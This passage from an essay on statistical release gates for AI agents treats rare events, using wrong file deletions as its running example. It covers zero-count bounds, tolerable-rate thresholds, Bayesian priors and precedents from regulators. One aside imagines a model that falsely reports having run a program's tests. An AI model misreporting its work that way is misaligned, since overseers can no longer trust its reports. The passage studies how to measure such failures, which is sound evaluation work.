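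Blocking release 21 also leaves release 20 in use. If both delete a wrong file once in 10,000 runs, the block prevents no deletions. It helps only if release 21 is worse, and the single event is modest evidence of that. If the rate had never changed, a single event in the 1,000 runs of releases 20 and 21 would fall in release 21 half the time, and a single event in all 10,500 runs would do so only 4.8 percent of the time. The second figure suggests that release 21 is worse, provided that the runs are independent and the earlier releases shared one rate. However, the developer would have asked the same question about whichever release recorded the first event, which weakens this evidence. The event does prove that the agent can misbehave, which is a stronger reason to fix it than to prefer release 20.

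### Fixing the test, reviewing events and shortening the list

Defenders of the rule can answer part of this by fixing the size of the test in advance, as MIL-STD-1916 does with its table of sample sizes, so that teams cannot gain by testing less. The developer should also fix the number of attempts. Fixing both makes the rule's error rates known but does not improve them.

A fixed test size is also hard to reconcile with the argument from proof. If one event shows that the agent can delete the wrong file, it does so whether it occurs in the official 500 runs or in 5,000 extra runs done out of curiosity. A developer who ignores the extra event gives up the argument, but counting it brings back the penalty on larger tests. To avoid this, the developer has to treat the gate as a statement about the rate and argue for a limit of zero events on the basis of which rates are tolerable.

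Another reply is to confirm each event before counting it. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. In the Princeton work, Rabanser and colleagues restricted the test to the other 26 tasks, and safety scores improved for almost all agents. Some of the recorded violations may therefore have come from faulty tasks, though the remaining tasks could also have been easier to do safely. Reviewing events takes little work when they are rare. Even with 30 metrics, each with an event rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer would expect only 1.5 events per release.

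Review removes the grader's mistakes, but it cannot remove false blocks caused by real events. All the percentages above already assume a grader that never errs, so review does not change them. Reviewing only the recorded events is also one-sided, because a reviewer can turn a failure into a pass but never finds the events that the grader missed. Review also gives the team room to argue that an event should not count, perhaps because the deleted file was only a cache or the user's request was unclear. A written definition of the event helps, as does a reviewer who has no stake in the release date.

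Limiting the rule to a few severe behaviours helps most. If the number of metrics drops from 30 to three, each with the same rate of 1 in 10,000, false blocks fall from 78 to 14 percent. Defence specifications have long sorted product characteristics into critical, major and minor, and Richter and Lorber recommended keeping those classes. The Princeton judge similarly places destructive operations and data loss in its highest severity range. The paper reports that high-severity violations are rare and that incorrect charges and refunds are the most common kind, so a gate limited to the worst events would probably have blocked far fewer than all 15 agents.

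Which events should block a release depends on how people use the agent. Rabanser and colleagues argue that requirements should rise with autonomy, because a person who approves each action can catch an error before it takes effect. For example, a wrong deletion command is a nuisance if the user must confirm it, but it may be a disaster if the agent works overnight unsupervised.

Severity also affects how often a single-event rule blocks acceptable releases, because more severe harms have lower tolerable rates. For the loss of a user's only copy of their work, the tolerable rate might be one in a million. A release exactly at that rate would fail a test of 500 runs 0.05 percent of the time and a test of 5,000 runs 0.5 percent of the time, so a larger test adds little risk of blocking an acceptable release. Even 30 such metrics with 500 runs each would block only 1.5 percent of acceptable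 releases. If the test records a confirmed event, the release is very probably far above the tolerable rate, and blocking it is justified even after only one event. But a pass provides almost no evidence that the rate is tolerable, because a release that destroys work once in 10,000 runs, 100 times too often, still passes the 500-run test 95 percent of the time.

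## The view that the threshold should come from the harm that can be tolerated

The number of runs in the file-deletion test, 500, is unrelated to how many wrong deletions users could tolerate. A developer can instead decide first what rate of wrong deletions is acceptable in use, then calculate how many runs are needed to show that a release stays below it. The calculation does not use results from earlier releases, so it works even though they all recorded zero.

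### From harm to a number of runs

The developer starts with the harm that one event does. Suppose a wrong deletion costs the user $200 of lost work on average, and the agent performs a million runs a month. If the developer will tolerate total user losses of $20,000 a month, that allows 100 wrong deletions, or 1 in every 10,000 runs.

The threshold can also be set without measuring harm in money. When a machine takes over a human task, the human error rate is an obvious yardstick. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable surgical robot could still reduce the risk to patients. They also advise choosing the unit carefully. Failures of flight controls matter most at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. Similarly,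 if an agent deletes the wrong files mostly at the end of long sessions, the developer should measure the rate per session.

The result also depends on what counts as an event. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran 90 risky prompts 100 times each and multiplied the failure rates by the expected number of queries. Google's small model Gemma 3N E4B would cause 5,361 incidents per 100,000 queries if only harmful answers count, and 19,504 if every failure to refuse also counts. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the same change raises the forecast only from 1,262 to 1,715. These forecasts hold only for queries as risky as the 90 prompts, and ordinary use would presumably produce far fewer incidents.

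The last choice is the confidence. At 95 percent, the rule of three gives about 3/p clean runs for a tolerable rate p.

| Tolerable rate | Events in a million runs at that rate | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If the tolerable failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the developer's usual test is about 60 times too small. Even if all 20 earlier releases shared one failure rate, their 10,000 clean runs combined would not be enough. On this view, testing was already inadequate before the deletion in release 21, and 500 clean runs would not have justified shipping that release.

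### Plans that allow an event or two

A test of 3/p runs that allows no events is hard on good releases. If a release's true rate is a tenth of the tolerable one, the expected number of events in the test is 0.3, and the chance of at least one is 26 percent. The developer can reduce these false blocks by running a longer test and allowing a few events. With c events allowed, the number of runs n has to satisfy

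e^(−np) × (1 + np + (np)²/2! + … + (np)^c/c!) = 0.05,

where the left side is the approximate chance that a release exactly at the tolerable rate records c events or fewer. For c = 0 this gives np ≈ 3.0, as before.

| Events allowed | Runs needed | Runs needed at 1 in 10,000 | Releases blocked at a tenth of the tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | about 30,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 4.7/p | about 47,000 | 8% |
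| 2 | 6.3/p | about 63,000 | 3% |

All three plans pass a release at the tolerable rate only 5 percent of the time, so the plan that allows two events is no more lenient at that rate than the plan that allows none. The longer plans are also less likely to pass worse releases. At twice the tolerable rate, a release passes the zero-event plan about once in 400 attempts and the two-event plan about once in 3,000. The two-event plan requires slightly more than twice as much testing as the zero-event plan.

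The developer has to choose the plan before the test. Suppose a team starts with the zero-event plan, sees one event, and then switches to the one-event plan by extending the test to 4.7/p runs. A release exactly at the tolerable rate then passes 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, and each further extension raises that chance.

If the tolerable rate is 1 percent, the plan that allows one event requires 473 runs, so release 21 would pass with its one wrong deletion in 500. If the tolerable rate is 1 in 10,000, the same plan requires about 47,000 runs, and the developer could ship release 21 if no more than one of them contained a wrong deletion.

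### How far a clean result should change a belief

The 95 percent is not the probability that a passing release is safe. Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to measure how much a test result should change someone's opinion. This ratio is the probability of the result if the risk is elevated, divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. Multiplying the odds of elevated risk before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

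Let the elevated rate be p and the acceptable rate rp, with r less than 1. Kaur mostly sets r at one half, because a halving of harm is what safety reports most often claim. For n clean runs the ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

With 520 prompts, an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable rate of 1 in 2,000, the likelihood ratio Λ₀ is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would still give elevated risk a probability of 44 percent after a clean test. If the rates were instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean test of 458 prompts would cut the odds of elevated risk by a factor of ten.

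Kaur bases the required ratio on how bad each of the two mistakes would be, rather than on the conventional 95 percent. If shipping an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds of elevated risk were O before the test, the developer should ship only when Λ₀ is at most 1/(L × O). For L = 100 and even odds, the clean result has to reduce the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 runs for an elevated rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000, about three times the numbers for 95 percent confidence.

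The same calculation applies to a test with one event, where the likelihood ratio is (1/r) × [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^(n − 1). For release 21, suppose the true rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The deletion multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 6.4, whereas a clean test of 500 runs would have multiplied them by 0.64. About four more clean tests of the same release would cancel the effect of the deletion.

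Kaur also works out when a clean result and a single failure carry equal weight. This happens at an elevated rate of roughly

ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)),

which is 1 in 750 for 520 prompts and r = 0.5. Below that rate the failure is the stronger evidence, and above it the clean result is. At an elevated rate of 1 in 100, for example, a clean result changes the odds by a factor of 14 and a single failure by a factor of 7.

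Kaur presents this as a correction to critics who think that clean benchmarks are nearly worthless, but a clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the elevated rate is in the narrow range between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. As Kaur notes, one failure is evidence of elevated risk only when the elevated rate is below twice the crossing rate, which is 1 in 375 here. If the elevated rate is 1 in 100, both a clean result and a single failure favour the acceptable rate, because 520 prompts would produce about five failures on average at the elevated rate and between two and three at the acceptable rate.

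### Eight public test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight public test suites without running any model. The audit took the number of prompts in each suite and assumed the same harm rates for all of them, so it shows what tests of those sizes can establish and does not rank their quality. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, the smallest mentioned, uses 250 harmless prompts to check whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench, the largest, has 2,100 multiple-choice questions.

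Seven of the eight suites have more than the 299 prompts needed to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100 with 95 percent confidence when no harmful responses are observed. None has the 2,995 needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce no harmful responses 73 percent of the time on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts and 12 percent of the time on SafetyBench's 2,100 questions. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, SafetyBench would need about 140 times as many questions and XSTest about 1,200 times as many prompts.

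The suites are worse at comparing two models. Kaur simulated tests of a model with a 1 percent harm rate and an improved model with a 0.5 percent rate, and counted how often a standard significance test detected the improvement.

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of detecting a halving from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

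Reaching an 80 percent chance would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. A developer can therefore have enough runs to show that release 21's rate is below a tolerable 1 percent but too few to tell whether it is better or worse than release 20. That favours a threshold based on the tolerable rate, which needs no comparison with earlier releases.

### Rates too low to test

Suppose the agent becomes popular and performs 10 million runs a month, and the event is now the loss of a user's only copy of their work, which the developer would tolerate once a month. The tolerable rate is then 1 in 10 million. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the actual rate is no higher takes about 30 million test runs without a loss, which is as many runs as users would perform in three months. The developer would have to complete these runs before release. At ten cents a run, they would cost $3 million,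 and the next release would need a new test.

The required number of runs also equals three times the monthly use divided by the number of tolerable events a month. A developer who tolerates 100 events a month has to test the equivalent of 3 percent of a month's use, whatever the size of the service. A developer who tolerates one event a month or fewer has to test at least three times a month's use.

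Kaur turns this difficulty into a boundary. If N is the largest number of independent runs that anyone can afford and τ the required likelihood ratio, a clean result cannot be strong enough when the elevated rate is below about

−ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

With 100,000 runs and r = 0.5, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000 for halving the odds and about 1 in 11,000 for cutting them by a factor of 100. Kaur concludes that below the boundary developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The 100,000 runs are an assumed budget, and a developer who can do ten times as many can test for rates ten times lower. A test that provokes harm much more often from unsafe models than from acceptable ones also moves the boundary. If an attack campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, one failed campaign provides as much evidence as about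 4,400 clean prompts at 1 in 1,000.

Littlewood and Strigini discuss the requirement that a critical system in an airliner have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The requirement is this strict because of the size of the fleet. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one catastrophic failure of a given critical system, and each aircraft has many such systems.

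In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such software. They assumed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or one failure per 10 billion hours. At that rate, the expected wait for the first failure is over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that a test ending at the first failure has a very high chance of rejecting a good system and a very high chance of accepting a bad one, so a satisfactory test would take even longer.

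Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell steadily as programmers removed bugs. The program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in the testing of a command and control system, because frequent faults show up early and the remaining ones are rare. When the estimated average time between failures was 289 units, the total testing time was 22 times that average, and when the average reached 1,054 units, the total was about 70 times the average. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long period without failures can rule that out.

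An AI developer has some advantages over an aircraft maker in testing for rare failures. Flight software handles ten or more inputs a second and is slow to test in real time, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent at once and needs to count only runs. A well-funded company can therefore test for a tolerable rate of 1 in 10,000, but it can't verify a rate of one in a billion by counting failures alone, however good its statistics.

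### Tasks that take several steps

A test can reach lower rates if the harm requires several steps and the developer tests each step separately. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyse a published test of whether two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models could complete a dangerous task with four milestones. The testers started each model ten times from a prepared state before each milestone, and each model failed all 40 attempts.

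Forty runs of the whole task with no successes would put an upper bound of 8.8 percent on the chance of success, at the 97.5 percent confidence used in the reanalysis. Testing the four milestones separately gives a much lower bound, because the model has to pass all of them. The worst case compatible with the record is an 8.8 percent chance at each milestone, and multiplying the four chances together gives about a 1 in 16,600 chance of completing the task.

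That figure is for one uninterrupted pass through the task, but an agent in use may try many times. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. In B attempts at single milestones, such a streak could begin at B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3)/16,600. This stays below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only one success at each milestone, and the same 40 clean runs support a bound below 1 percent for only ten attempts.

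The difference grows with the number of attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that keeping the risk below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts takes about 1,200 clean runs if failures erase all progress and about 16 million if they erase none. A developer using this method therefore has to know what the agent can save between attempts, such as notes, credentials or half-finished code.

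Multiplying the step probabilities is valid only if the chance of each step stays below its bound even when the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the file agent can destroy a user's work only by choosing the wrong folder and then confirming a warning. If separate tests show that each mistake happens in less than 1 percent of runs, multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in 10,000. But an agent that has misunderstood which folder the user meant will probably make both mistakes, so the true rate could be close to 1 percent. The developer would have to test how often the agent confirms the warning in runs where it chose the wrong folder on its own.

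### Reactor indicators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses both past performance and tolerable risk to set thresholds. Its staff's *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (SECY-99-007, 1999) proposed judging power plants partly by numerical indicators, such as the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns. Each indicator puts a plant in a green, white, yellow or red band.

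The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that the staff generally used the industry's record to set the border between green and white, choosing a value that about 95 percent of plants stayed within. For the higher borders, they used computer models of reactor accidents where they could. They increased the number of shutdowns in the model until the estimated frequency of core damage rose by 1 in 100,000 per year, and set the border between white and yellow there. The border between yellow and red is set at an increase of 1 in 10,000 per year.

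For unplanned shutdowns, the three thresholds are 3, 6 and 25 per 7,000 hours of operation, or about a year. A plant with four shutdowns is unusual and may receive extra attention from the NRC, but the NRC considers the loss of safety margin unacceptable only above 25. It thus uses a percentile to set the threshold for looking more closely and bases the threshold for having to step in on accident risk.

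Not every threshold in this precedent comes from risk data. Two indicators, for unplanned power changes and for failures of safety functions, have no yellow or red band because the staff could not connect them directly to such data. Other thresholds come from legal limits or professional judgement. For example, the staff used judgement to set the thresholds for an indicator, introduced in January 2025, that counts prolonged losses of emergency equipment or facilities. A single loss in a quarter puts a plant in the white band, and three put it in the yellow band. A single loss therefore leads to closer attention but does not shut the plant.

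An AI developer rarely has anything like a reactor accident model. The lack of one matters little for wrong deletions, because the deletion is itself the harm. But if the metric counts, for example, how often a model falsely reports having run a program's tests, the developer would have to estimate how often a false report leads to faulty software in use and how much damage that software does.

### The objection that tolerable rates are invented

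Critics can object that the $200 and the $20,000 in the example are unsupported guesses, and that different guesses would have given a different threshold. The NRC's numbers have a similar weakness. According to its manual, regulation contains no clear numerical definition of unacceptable risk. The staff took the figure of 1 in 100,000 from guidance on changes to reactor licences.

Supporters of this view reply that every threshold implies a tolerable rate, even if no one has stated it. For any threshold, one can calculate the event rate at which a release still has a 5 percent chance of passing. The threshold has at least a 95 percent chance of blocking a release only if the release's event rate is that high or higher.

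| Gate | Implied tolerable rate | Wrong deletions in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| No events in 100 runs | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| At most four events in 500 runs | 1.8% | 18,000 |
| No events in 500 runs | 0.60% | 6,000 |
| At most two events in 63,000 runs | 0.01% | 100 |

A rule that requires zero deletions in 500 runs reliably stops only releases that would delete about 6,000 files or more in a million runs, though the developer who sets it may believe it tolerates none. The percentile band built on 20 zeros implies the same number. To know whether 6,000 is too many, the developer has to decide how many deletions would be acceptable. If it is too many, the test needs more runs.

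Thresholds taken from data can also be arbitrary. For one indicator, the success rate in emergency drills, the NRC's staff started from an industry average of 96 percent and subtracted a "standard deviation" of 9.7 points, calculated as the square root of the average. They admitted that this might not be rigorous and rounded the result up to 90 percent. For the 120 or so drill tasks that a plant performs in two years, the usual formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The threshold may be sensible, but the agreement of the experts who accepted it is better evidence for it than this calculation.

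The reply is right that nobody can avoid choosing a number, but it doesn't justify any particular one, and honest estimates of harm can easily differ by a factor of ten. The required number of runs is proportional to 1/p, so lowering the tolerable rate p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 increases the test from 3,000 runs to 300,000. The average harm can also mislead when most deletions are trivial and a few are disastrous. Separate tolerable rates for minor and severe losses then work better than a single rate.

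A team can also choose the tolerable rate to fit its budget. If it can afford 3,000 runs, it may call 1 in 1,000 tolerable because it can afford to test that rate. The developer can make this harder by having someone who is responsible for the harm, and not for the release date, set the rate before anyone calculates the cost of the test.

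## The view that prior evidence should fill the gap left by zero counts

Supporting a tolerable rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, and the developer in the running example has only 10,000 runs. But the developer knows how earlier agents behaved, what changed in the new release and how often the agent makes similar mistakes, such as overwriting a file. Many statisticians would include this knowledge in the calculation as a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible event rate before the test. Combining the prior with the test results produces a posterior distribution, which gives the probability that the rate is below any chosen limit, something the upper bounds in the earlier sections cannot provide.

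### One imaginary event or half of one

The usual prior for an event rate is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). It works as if the developer had already seen a events in a + b runs. If the test then records r events in n runs, the posterior is Beta(a + r, b + n − r). After a clean test the average of the posterior is

a / (a + b + n).

The numerator of this fraction, a, comes entirely from the prior because there were no events in the test. More runs without events lower the estimate but leave a unchanged.

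People who want to assume as little as possible often use one of two priors. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally probable. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more probability near 0 and near 100 percent. Before any test, the probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 is 0.1 percent under the uniform prior and 2 percent under the Jeffreys prior. The table applies both priors to the file-deletion test, assuming that all releases share one rate.

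| | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate after 0 events in 10,000 runs | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 95% limit on the rate | 0.030% (3.0/n) | 0.019% (1.9/n) |
| Probability that the rate exceeds 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 16% |
| The same probability after release 21's one event | 72% | 55% |

If each wrong deletion costs $200 and the agent runs a million times a month, the expected loss after the clean baseline is $20,000 a month under the uniform prior and $10,000 under the Jeffreys prior. The priors differ by only half an imaginary event, but if the developer tolerates a loss of $20,000 a month, that difference puts the agent either at the limit or at half of it.

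A real event reduces the influence of the prior. *First time seeing a rare event* gives a two-sided 95 percent interval of about 0.1/N to 4.7/N for the event rate after one event in N runs, under the Jeffreys prior. For the 10,500 runs through release 21, that is roughly 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,200.

Statisticians disagree about which prior is the better default. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the uniform prior for small AI benchmarks. In their simulated tests with 100 questions, standard 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, while intervals from the uniform prior contained it about 95 percent of the time. However, the simulation drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 100 percent, so the uniform prior was correct by construction. An even spread is more plausible for exam scores than for rates of wrong deletions. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large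 Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses the Jeffreys prior for how often a model refuses each of 100 harmful prompts, because a model will probably refuse a given prompt either almost always or almost never. That reasoning supports the Jeffreys prior for single prompts, but not for the average rate across many prompts.

People also use these priors to "smooth" zero counts, so that a table shows a small positive rate. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* presents the Jeffreys version, (events + ½)/(runs + 1), alongside the raw rate, and OpenAI uses it too. For one release with 500 clean runs, it gives 0.1 percent. A developer who smooths each of the 20 releases and then averages them also gets 0.1 percent. That is 20 times the 0.005 percent from smoothing the pooled count once, because smoothing each release separately adds ten imaginary events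 in total. Smoothing does not fix the percentile band either, because all 20 values are still equal. If the tests had differed in length, the smoothed rates would differ only because of that.

### The contrast agent and the newborn

Winkler and colleagues argue that no prior is neutral when the count is zero. For the new contrast agent, which had no reactions in 167 patients, they tried symmetric priors from Beta(1, 1) down towards Beta(0, 0), all of which statisticians have proposed as uninformative. The 95 percent upper limit on the risk ranged from 1.8 percent to almost zero. With no reactions in ten patients, the top of that range would be 23.8 percent. These priors also conflict with what radiologists believe, because each assigns a 50 percent probability, before any data, to the agent harming more than half of all patients.

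They prefer to base the prior on what is known. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15 percent of patients, so they used that rate as the prior's average. They also judged, with 95 percent certainty, that the new agent's risk was below 0.75 percent. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both figures. After the 167 patients with no serious reactions, the average risk is 0.022 percent and the 95 percent upper limit is 0.11 percent, a sixteenth of the rule of three's limit.

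The example also shows how hard it is to state prior beliefs accurately. Its prior gives a probability of nearly three quarters to risks below 1 in 100,000, which would make the new agent at least 150 times safer than the old one. As a result, observing no reactions in only 167 patients cuts the estimated risk by a factor of seven. With the same data, a prior with the same average but the weight of one reaction in 667 patients would give an average of 0.12 percent and an upper limit of 0.36 percent. Asking an expert for only an average and an upper limit leaves out how likely they think rates close to zero are, and those rates matter most after a test with no reactions.

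Their other argument is that a cautious bound on a false-positive rate can understate the probability of illness. The newborn daughter of one of the authors was the first to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To find the probability that she was ill, they needed the test's false-positive rate, but the record contained no false positives. Using the raw rate of zero makes her illness certain. The "cautious" upper bound of 3/13,000 gives a 1.8 percent probability that she had the disorder (1.7 percent with the inputs printed in the paper). Using medical advice, they chose a Beta(1, 999) prior, which, combined with the 13,000 negatives, gives an average false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and a 5.3 percent probability of illness, about three times the probability from the cautious bound.

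The same thing can happen with release 21. The grader had raised no false alarms in 10,000 runs before it reported the wrong deletion. Suppose real deletions happen once in 20,000 runs and the grader catches them all. With the upper bound of 3 in 10,000 as the false-alarm rate, the reported deletion has a 14 percent chance of being real. With the uniform prior's average of 1 in 10,000, it has a 33 percent chance. A developer who is careful about the grader becomes careless about the agent. (Reading the log of that run would be better than either calculation.)

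Winkler and colleagues conclude that it is better to be candid than conservative, and to pass on the whole posterior distribution instead of one pessimistic estimate. They are right about expected losses, which are calculated by multiplying the average by the number of runs. Using the upper bound would triple the estimated loss. A release gate still needs a limit, but the developer can apply it at the end, to the quantity the decision depends on.

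### A band for the next 500 runs

The posterior also gives a predictive band, which a percentile range could not. For each possible rate, one calculates the chance of a given number of events in the next m runs, then averages over the posterior. Under the uniform prior, after n clean runs,

P(at least one event) = m / (n + m + 1),

P(at least two events) = m(m − 1) / [(n + m)(n + m + 1)].

With n = 10,000 and m = 500, the probability of at least one event is 4.8 percent and of at least two is 0.23 percent. The Jeffreys prior gives 2.4 and 0.09 percent. If nothing has changed, a single event is unusual but expected occasionally, while two are very unlikely. This supports investigating a release at one event and blocking it at two. Under this rule, release 21 would be investigated.

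A developer who distrusts priors can get nearly the same numbers from Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that all the recorded events would land in the new release if the 10,500 runs were shuffled. That probability is 4.8 percent for one event, as before, and 0.23 percent for two.

The band moves with the length of the next test.

| Events in the next test | 500 runs, uniform | 500 runs, Jeffreys | 5,000 runs, uniform | 5,000 runs, Jeffreys |
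|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 4.8% | 2.4% | 33% | 18% |
| At least 2 | 0.23% | 0.09% | 11% | 4.7% |
| At least 3 | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| At least 5 | almost never | almost never | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| At least 6 | almost never | almost never | 0.1% | 0.04% |

Suppose the developer investigates when a count has a chance below 1 in 20 and blocks when the chance is below 1 in 400. For a test of 5,000 runs, the uniform prior leads to investigating at three events and blocking at six, and the Jeffreys prior to investigating at two and blocking at five. Adding runs to the test no longer increases false alarms, as it did with the band from 0 to 0.

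The rule of three gives an upper limit on the expected number of events in another test of the same length, but the actual number also varies by chance. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) correct the common mistake of treating three as a limit on the actual number. Under the uniform prior, the chance of at least k events in the second test is about ½ to the power k, so that test will have at most three events only 94 percent of the time. They suggest a "Rule of Four", since the second test will have at most four events 97 percent of the time.

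The band tests whether the rate has changed, and it can miss a bad release. If an agent deletes a wrong file once in 1,000 runs, the 500-run band has a 9 percent chance of blocking it and a 30 percent chance of triggering an investigation. If the agent does so once in 100 runs, the band has a 96 percent chance of blocking it. The band does not determine whether 1 in 1,000 is acceptable, which depends on the rate chosen as tolerable.

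The band also assumes that the rate is above zero. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024), in *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, take up an old suggestion by Jeffreys that the prior should put a lump of probability on exactly zero. If the developer gives even odds to a rate of exactly zero and spreads the rest uniformly, 10,000 clean runs raise the probability of zero to 99.99 percent. The chance of any event in the next 500 runs is about 1 in 210,000, so the band becomes a single-event rule. A lump makes sense if the operating system should refuse every deletion, since one deletion would mean the protection had failed. It is hard to justify for an agent with a working delete command.

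### How much the earlier releases should count

All these figures give runs of earlier releases the same weight as runs of release 21, which can hide a serious deterioration. Suppose release 21 had deleted wrong files in five of its 500 runs, a rate of 1 percent. The predictive band would block it, but a developer who added the five events to the pooled record would calculate an average rate of 0.06 percent and a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

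Drug regulators have the same problem when a company wants to count adult data in a trial on children. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, says that undiscounted adult results would often meet the criteria for success by themselves and overwhelm the children's results. One remedy it describes is a power prior, which counts each old observation as a fixed fraction of a new one. If each earlier run counts as a tenth of a new one, the baseline shrinks to the equivalent of 1,000 runs, and after five deletions the probability that release 21's rate is below 1 in 1,000 is 0.4 percent instead of 95 percent.

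A mixture prior adjusts the weight given to the earlier record in light of the new results. The developer states a probability that the record applies to release 21 and adds a second prior in case it doesn't. The result depends heavily on the second prior. If that prior is uniform, one deletion in 500 runs *raises* the probability that the record applies from 50 to 96 percent, because the expected count under a uniform prior is about 250 deletions. If the second prior is instead equivalent to one event in 100 runs, the same deletion lowers the probability from 50 to 25 percent. The uniform prior therefore makes a bad release nearly impossible to recognise from a single event, even though it looks neutral.

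A hierarchical model uses the data to help set the weight given to prior evidence. It treats the rate for each release or behaviour as a draw from a common distribution, and estimates the average and spread of that distribution along with the individual rates. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. Suppose the agent also overwrites, moves and renames wrong files, at an average rate of 1 in 2,000 runs. If the rates of these mistakes typically vary by about a third of their average, the evidence from them counts as roughly ten events in 20,000 runs, and the estimate for deletions after 10,000 clean runs is 1 in 3,000. If the rates vary by as much as their average, the evidence counts as one event in 2,000 runs, and the estimate is 1 in 12,000.

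*Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) does something similar for power grids. Some generators and cables had no unplanned trips in four years, and a rate of zero would have removed them from the risk calculation, however large they were. The model therefore gives each one a prior based on its class of technology, such as nuclear or wind. The estimate for a cable with 53 recorded trips comes mostly from the data, while the estimate for wind farms with none comes mostly from the prior.

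Borrowing information across groups can also reveal real differences. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) compares two simulated models on three tasks, one of which has few questions. A bootstrap interval for the difference in accuracy ran from −5.9 to 1.0 percentage points, which includes zero, so it missed a true difference. A hierarchical model reduces the noise from the small task. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies hierarchical models to a single AI system, with prompt templates as the groups, to estimate on a small budget how much the wording matters.

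A hierarchical model also accounts for the number of groups. In an example from *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), an agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each, and the standard error is 0.073 instead of the 0.025 that 400 independent attempts would give. The developer's 10,000 runs likewise come from only 20 releases.

Twenty zeros provide very little information about the spread, so the prior on the spread determines how much the model borrows. Comparing models on past data doesn't solve this problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fitted separate and partly pooled models to five tasks and chose a pooled one based on how well it predicted held-out data. With 20 zeros, that comparison would strongly favour pooling, because the pooled model assigns the highest probability to the next result being zero.

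The developer has to judge whether the releases are exchangeable. According to the FDA's draft, this means that seeing the results without their labels should not help anyone guess which label belongs to which result. If release 21 came with a new file-handling tool, anyone shown one bad result among 21 would guess that it came from release 21, so the statistical model should not treat that release as just another draw.

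Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, quantify this kind of doubt by asking how far a self-driving car's clean record in winter supports a claim about summer. They assume 80 percent confidence that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000, and 90 percent confidence that summer is no worse than winter, then use the least favourable prior consistent with those assumptions. A thousand clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 clean summer scenarios, the winter record raises confidence that the summer rate is below 1 in 1,000 from 84.4 to 89.9 percent, and the gain levels off. The analysis keeps the car the same and leaves software updates to future work, so it does not cover a new release of an agent.

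### Choosing a convenient prior

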